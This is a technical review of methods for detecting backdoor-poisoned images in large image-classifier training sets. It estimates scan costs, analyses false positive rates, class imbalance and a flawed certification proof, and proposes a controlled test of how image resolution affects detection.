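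The sensitivity tests show that TRIM can easily damage clean images. Raising the segmentation ratio, which controls how many candidate regions TRIM may repaint, from 0.15 to 0.50 reduced clean accuracy from 78.5% to 38.2%. Lowering the similarity needed to reuse a verdict from 0.95 to 0.80 reduced it from 73.1% to 24.9%, most likely because TRIM then treated more harmless regions as known triggers. In a further test on CIFAR-10 with 7×7 triggers, TRIM left the *BadNets* patch with an ASR of only 0.55%. Clean accuracy reportedly rose from 82.3% to 87.2%, which is odd because TRIM paints over parts of clean images.

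The published running times are also inconsistent. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that repainting takes 7.17 seconds per ImageNet-10 image with 51 regions, but that a single repainting with Stable Diffusion takes 5.87 seconds. Repainting all 51 regions one after another would take about five minutes. Even if stored verdicts meant that only 28% of the regions needed repainting, it would take 83 seconds. Processing many regions at once might explain part of the gap, but they don't mention doing this. In another test, raising the minimum region size from 64 to 128 pixels cut the time from 7.19 to 2.14 seconds, although the number of regions fell only from 52 to 49. It would therefore be safer to time TRIM on a sample before running it on a whole dataset.

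## Planning a scan of a large dataset and checking its results

Scan time depends heavily on the method. An outlier search on stored features can cover millions of images in minutes, while repainting suspicious regions of a single photograph can take seconds. A defender with a large dataset therefore has to choose which images to test with the slower methods. They also need a plan for false alarms, because a 5% false positive rate would wrongly flag tens of thousands of images in a dataset of a million.

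### What a scan costs

The time for a scan is roughly

N · k · c + C · s

where N is the number of images, k the number of passes through the model per image and c the time for one pass. If the method also searches for a trigger in each class, C is the number of classes and s the time per class. Training the model comes on top of this.

The second term doesn't grow with the dataset. Running Neural Cleanse on 1,000 classes takes about six days on one graphics processor (GPU), whether the model was trained on a million images or a billion. The first term grows in proportion to N, so for very large datasets it may take less computing time to check the trained model than to check every image.

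Higher resolution mainly increases c. Going from 224×224 to 1024×1024 gives a vision transformer about 21 times as many tokens (4,096 instead of 196). With n tokens of d numbers each, a standard transformer layer needs about

12nd² + 2n²d

multiplications. The first part covers the operations that treat each token separately, and it grows 21-fold. The second part covers attention, which compares every token with every other, and it grows 437-fold. The total depends on how the work divides between them. In ViT-B/16, a common model with d = 768, attention accounts for 4% of the multiplications at 224×224 and 47% at 1024×1024. A complete pass therefore costs about 38 times as much at the higher resolution.

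Cutting the photograph into tiles can take less computation. Twenty-five overlapping tiles of 224×224 cover a 1024×1024 image and need 25 ordinary passes instead of 38. If neighbouring tiles overlap by 24 pixels, any mark up to 25 pixels wide fits inside at least one of them at its original size. But keeping the false positive rate at 5% per photograph requires a rate of about 0.2% per tile, assuming the tiles' errors are independent.

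### A two-stage scan of ImageNet

ImageNet's standard training set contains 1,281,167 photographs. At TRIM's published time of 7.17 seconds per image, searching them all for triggers would take about 106 days on one GPU. If a quick screen first selects 5% of the images, searching only those would take about 5 days.

Randomized probability perturbation is one candidate for the screen. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) add random noise to each image and flag the images whose predictions hardly change. The model processes each image four times, once without noise and three times with it. Their ViT-B/16 took 0.036 seconds per image on an A100 processor. At that rate, ImageNet would take about 13 hours.

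Training the screening model takes longer than running it. Lin and colleagues needed 2.4 hours to train for 100 epochs on about 13,000 photographs. At that speed, 100 epochs on all of ImageNet would take almost 10 days.

| Step | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|
| Train the screening model | 9.7 days |
| Screen every image | 0.5 days |
| Search the flagged 5% for triggers | 5.3 days |
| Search every image for triggers instead | 106 days |

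These estimates combine timings from different experiments and possibly different processors. The trigger search time is particularly uncertain. If each image takes 83 seconds, as some of TRIM's other timings suggest, searching the flagged 5% would take 62 days.

Stopping training early produces more false alarms, and searching them can take up much of the time saved. In Lin and colleagues' tests on a balanced version of CIFAR-10, training for 20 epochs instead of 100 lowered the share of poisoned images found from 98.5% to 88.1% and raised the false positive rate from 4.5% to 9.8%. If the same rates held on ImageNet, the defender would save about 8 days of training but spend nearly 6 days searching the additional false alarms.

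The choice of screen also depends on how the model was trained. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) argue in *DEFUSE* that outlier searches based on local density, like the one that worked on CLIP, don't carry over to models trained on images without captions. Their method uses a diffusion model to generate a new picture from an image's features, then checks whether it shows the same content as the original. A photograph of a dog with a trigger for "banana" might produce a picture of a banana. Generating a picture for every image takes a lot of compute, so this check would fit better in the second stage.

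### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose ImageNet contains 500 poisoned images, and the screen catches 95% of them while flagging 5% of clean images. It would flag 475 poisoned images and about 64,000 clean ones, so only about one in 136 flagged images would be poisoned. For half the flagged images to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.037%.

A second test improves these odds. If it keeps 90% of the poisoned images and only 1% of the clean ones, about 430 poisoned and 640 clean images remain, few enough for a person to look through. This assumes that the two tests make different mistakes. Both could flag a clean photograph whose classification depends on one small, striking object. If the second test kept 10% of the clean images instead of 1%, only 6% of the remaining images would be poisoned. A second test also cannot recover the 25 poisoned images that the screen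 missed.

Counting the flags in each class can reveal the attack much sooner. An average ImageNet class has about 1,280 images, so the screen should flag about 64 clean ones, give or take eight. If the attacker relabelled all 500 poisoned images as "bird", that class would have about 540 flags. It would still stand out even if some clean classes had three or four times the average false positive rate. The count is less useful when the target class is very large. In a class of 100,000 images, the screen would flag about 5,000 clean ones, and a slightly higher false positive rate could add as many flags as the 475 from the poisoned images.

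Precision matters less to a defender who only wants a safe training set, because they can discard every flagged image. They would lose 5% of the clean images, which may hardly affect accuracy. But Lin and colleagues warn that unrepresentative calibration images can lead to different false positive rates across classes, especially for underrepresented groups. The defender should therefore check how much of each class would remain before discarding anything.

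### How RPP sets its threshold

RPP scores an image x by averaging the largest change in any class probability over J noisy copies:

score(x) = (1/J) · Σ ‖p(x) − p(x + εⱼ)‖∞

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities and εⱼ is random noise with standard deviation σ. In the experiments, J is 3. Suppose a stamped picture of a car has a 99% probability of "bird", and the noisy copies have 97%, 98% and 96%. If no other class changes more, the score is 0.02. If a clean picture of a car drops from 90% to 60%, 40% and 50%, its score is at least 0.40. Low scores are suspicious because a strong trigger keeps the prediction stable.

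The defender sets the threshold with a small set of trusted clean images. With 100 such images and a target false positive rate α of 5%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. A new clean image from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of scoring no higher than the threshold is 6/101, or 5.9%. In general, the expected false positive rate with n trusted clean images is at most α + 1/(n + 1).

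This limit applies to the average over many possible calibration sets. With 100 calibration images, the false positive rate for a single set has a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, and about one set in 17 gives a rate above 10%. On ImageNet, 2.3 points is about 30,000 flags, so a defender can't tell from the total number of flags whether the dataset contains 500 poisoned images.

Lin and colleagues tested the limit by drawing calibration sets 300 times from CIFAR-10. With 100 calibration images and α at 5%, they report a 95th percentile false positive rate of 4.0 to 5.5%. The formula in their proof gives about 10%, so the published values look more like averages.

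Many of the rates in the detection experiments exceed the 6% limit. The table shows results with calibration images drawn from the same class distribution as the training set. In the columns marked "100:1", the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest.

| Dataset | Native size | Classes | Found, balanced | False positives, balanced | Found, 100:1 | False positives, 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
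| SVHN (house numbers) | 32×32 | 10 | 99.7% | 11.6% | 98.9% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 10 | 98.0% | 5.8% | 86.1% | 3.8% |
| TinyImageNet subset | 64×64 | 50 | 100% | 1.7% | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet10 | Varies, larger | 10 | 97.8% | 7.3% | 88.5% | 12.0% |

False positives seem to increase with resolution in the 100:1 columns but not in the balanced columns, where TinyImageNet has the lowest rate and SVHN, with some of the smallest images, has the highest. The comparison also uses three different networks across the datasets, so neither pattern isolates the effect of resolution. ImageNet10 has only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

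One possible reason for the high rates is that the model has already trained on the images it screens, but not on the calibration images. Models usually fit their training images more closely, so noise may change their predictions on those images less. Clean training images would then score lower than the calibration images and cause more false alarms. A defender could reduce this problem by splitting the dataset in two and screening each half with a model trained on the other, as long as each half contains enough poisoned images for its model to learn the trigger.

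The table also provides little evidence about small patches, because the attack that Lin and colleagues call "BadNets" in these tests uses the whole-image chessboard pattern from *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*.

### What the certificate covers

Lin and colleagues describe RPP as certified, meaning that a proof guarantees detection under stated conditions. They claim that RPP always detects a triggered image if the trigger's L2 norm is at least

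R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here p is the target class's probability for the triggered image, ζ is the detection threshold, and q is an upper limit on how often the model assigns the image to the target class when the image has noise but no trigger. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.5 and q = 0.2, R is about 0.82.

The published proof doesn't support this claim. It assumes that the score is no higher than ζ and concludes that the norm must be at least R. This shows that RPP misses triggers weaker than R, but not that it always detects stronger ones. Suppose a model responds to a trigger only when the pixels match it closely. Noise would then change the prediction a lot and give the image a high score, even if the trigger's norm is well above R. A valid guarantee would need an upper limit on how much noise can change the prediction, but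 the proof gives only a lower limit.

In experiments on balanced MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 0.3% of images poisoned, stronger triggers were both more effective and easier to detect. A trigger with a norm of 4 had an ASR of only 39%. At a norm of 6, the ASR was 52% and RPP found 73% of the poisoned images. At a norm of 8, the ASR was 91% and RPP found 97%.

An attacker can compensate for a weak trigger by poisoning more images. In a CIFAR-10 test with trigger norms below 0.8, Lin and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data to keep the ASR above 90%. RPP found 99.7% of the poisoned images in the balanced dataset, but its false positive rate rose to 15.9%. When the largest class had 200 times as many images as the smallest, RPP found only 46.5% of the poisoned images.

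Image width doesn't appear in the formula for R, but resolution could still affect RPP through the clean images. Neighbouring pixels in a large photograph often carry similar information, so a network may average out noise that would change its prediction for a smaller image. Clean images would then look more like poisoned ones unless the defender added more noise. The experiments show no clear sign of this effect, since RPP worked with noise levels from 0.1 to 3 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.1 to 2 on ImageNet10.

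### The effect of class imbalance

Large collections usually have a few common classes and many rare ones, which can help an attacker. A model trained on such data already tends to predict the common classes, so a backdoor that targets one of them is easier to implant. In MNIST versions where one digit far outnumbered the other nine, Lin and colleagues relabelled poisoned images of rare digits as the common one. In the most imbalanced version, 18 poisoned images, or 0.3% of the dataset, gave an attack success rate above 95%.

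Imbalance also weakens the detectors. For the chessboard trigger, the table shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images each method found, followed by its false positive rate.

| Method | Balanced | 100:1 | 200:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 93.1% / 5.6% | 29.7% / 5.3% | 0.1% / 0% |
| Activation Clustering | 97.8% / 2.8% | 39.2% / 0.4% | 0% / 0% |
| Confusion Training | 93.9% / 8.7% | 0% / 14.0% | 0% / 3.2% |
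| SCALE-UP | 100% / 19.3% | 90.7% / 45.3% | 67.3% / 54.1% |
| IBD-PSC | 99.4% / 4.5% | 85.4% / 12.0% | 51.7% / 17.8% |
| RPP | 98.5% / 5.9% | 100% / 9.2% | 83.3% / 14.3% |

Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering fail because a few poisoned images barely affect the variation within a very large target class. SCALE-UP wrongly treats clean images as suspicious because the model also keeps predicting the common class when they are altered.

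RPP tests each image separately and adjusts its threshold to the data, which may explain its better results. But its advantage was smaller for other triggers. At 200:1, it found between 42% and 76% of the poisoned images for the nine other attacks. Lin and colleagues also tuned the competing methods for imbalanced data only when the original method did.

The results on ten classes from iNaturalist, a naturally imbalanced collection of wildlife photographs, give a better idea of what to expect in practice. RPP found 75 to 87% of the poisoned images there, depending on the attack, with false positive rates of 11 to 24%. A 24% rate would send about 310,000 images from a dataset the size of ImageNet to the second stage, which would then take over 25 days.

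### How other defences scale to ImageNet

Most published defences offer little guidance on scans of this size. In *The Last Line of Defense* (2025), Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, the full 1,000-class dataset. About 5% of the papers reported running times, and 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence.

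The researchers then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, and the successful runs took over 170 days of computing time. On ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift, which selects a clean subset of the training data, worked well on all four networks. It kept the ASR at or below about 1% and clean accuracy between roughly 66 and 80%. The table shows averages at 1% poisoning for Meta-Sift and two methods that filter out suspicious images.

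| Defence | ASR, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ASR, ImageNet-1K | Clean accuracy, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |
| SCALE-UP | 62.4% | 63.2% | 84.7% | 19.6% |
| Spectral Signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% | 16.0% |

Meta-Sift's far better result on the dataset with larger images doesn't show that resolution helped it. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was only 12.6% even without an attack, so unsuitable settings are a more likely cause of its poor result there than the trigger. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings throughout and acknowledge that this probably made some defences look worse than they are.

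The ImageNet-1K results also cover fewer attacks, because two of the five had ASRs below 2% without any defence and so couldn't be used to evaluate defences. One of the two was a clean-label attack, which poisons only images from the target class. An ImageNet class makes up about 0.1% of the dataset, so even poisoning the whole class would not reach the 0.5% rate used for the other attacks.

Many ImageNet-1K runs exceeded time limits of 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-100, and a 224×224 input has 49 times as many pixels as a 32×32 one. If running time is proportional to the total number of pixels, a method that takes one minute on CIFAR-100 takes about 21 hours on ImageNet. Running time grows even faster for methods that compare every pair of images.

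Abad and colleagues tested trigger inversion only on MNIST and CIFAR-100, so their results don't show how well it works on large photographs. They also describe running the model detectors on ten poisoned models, which gives a detection rate but no false positive rate.

### A controlled test of resolution

None of these experiments isolates the effect of resolution on detection, and no published study appears to separately vary native resolution, trigger size in pixels and trigger size relative to the image. Abad and colleagues (2023) measured attacks rather than detection, and Wang and colleagues varied patch size only on 32×32 images.

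*BackdoorIDS* (2026), which describes a detector for pretrained image models, attributes one model's resistance to noise to its 224×224 inputs. It attributes the same model's faster decline under strong JPEG compression to high-resolution images losing more detail. The model with smaller images was also backdoored with a different attack, so resolution may not explain either difference.

A better test would start with photographs at least 896 pixels wide and make copies at 224, 448 and 896 pixels. All three sets would have the same pictures, labels and number of poisoned images. The researchers would add a square trigger of the same contrast after resizing, then train and test each model at the images' stored size.

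An image's size and the trigger's pixel count determine the trigger's relative size, so changing one of these three quantities always changes at least one other. A grid of image and trigger sizes can still hold each quantity constant in turn. The table shows the share of the image that the trigger covers.

| Image size | 4×4 trigger | 8×8 trigger | 16×16 trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 0.032% | 0.13% | 0.51% |
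| 448×448 | 0.008% | 0.032% | 0.13% |
| 896×896 | 0.002% | 0.008% | 0.032% |

Each row varies trigger size at one resolution, and each column varies resolution with a fixed number of trigger pixels. In the three cells marked 0.032%, the trigger has the same size relative to the image. If a detector performs equally well in those cells but gets worse down each column, relative size probably explains its performance. If its performance stays the same down each column, the number of trigger pixels matters more.

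Two further comparisons would separate the effects of native and input resolution. Enlarging the 224-pixel copies to 896 pixels before adding the trigger increases the pixel count without adding detail. Adding the trigger to the 896-pixel copies and then shrinking them to 224 shows how much of the effect comes from resizing.

Before running any detector, the researchers would have to measure the ASR in every cell, since a 4×4 trigger might not work at all at 896×896. Poisoning more images until the trigger works would solve that problem but could make the poisoned images easier to find, because some detectors depend on the share of images that are poisoned. The researchers would therefore do best to report results both for a fixed number of poisoned images and for a fixed ASR.

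Repeated runs are also necessary. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the ASR after defence varied widely for more than half of the methods. Five runs per cell, plus five clean models at each resolution, means training 60 models. If training a ViT-B/16 on ten ImageNet classes takes 2.4 hours at 224×224, the whole grid would take about 62 GPU-days, roughly a third of the computing time Abad and colleagues used.

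Such a test also needs enough clean images to measure low false positive rates. In the ImageNet example, half the flags are correct when the false positive rate is 0.037%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below that level, the researchers would need to test about 8,100 clean images without a false alarm, so a hundred calibration images are far too few.

A defender can also use planted triggers to check a real scan. They could add triggers of several sizes to a few hundred images in a copy of the dataset, give each trigger its own target class, and train the screening model on that copy. If the model learns a trigger but the scan misses most of the images containing it, the scan isn't suitable for triggers of that size. With 300 planted images and a true detection rate of 95%, the measured rate would usually be within about 2.5 percentage points of that. The defender would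 then train the final model on the original dataset. This check can't measure how well the scan detects other kinds of trigger.
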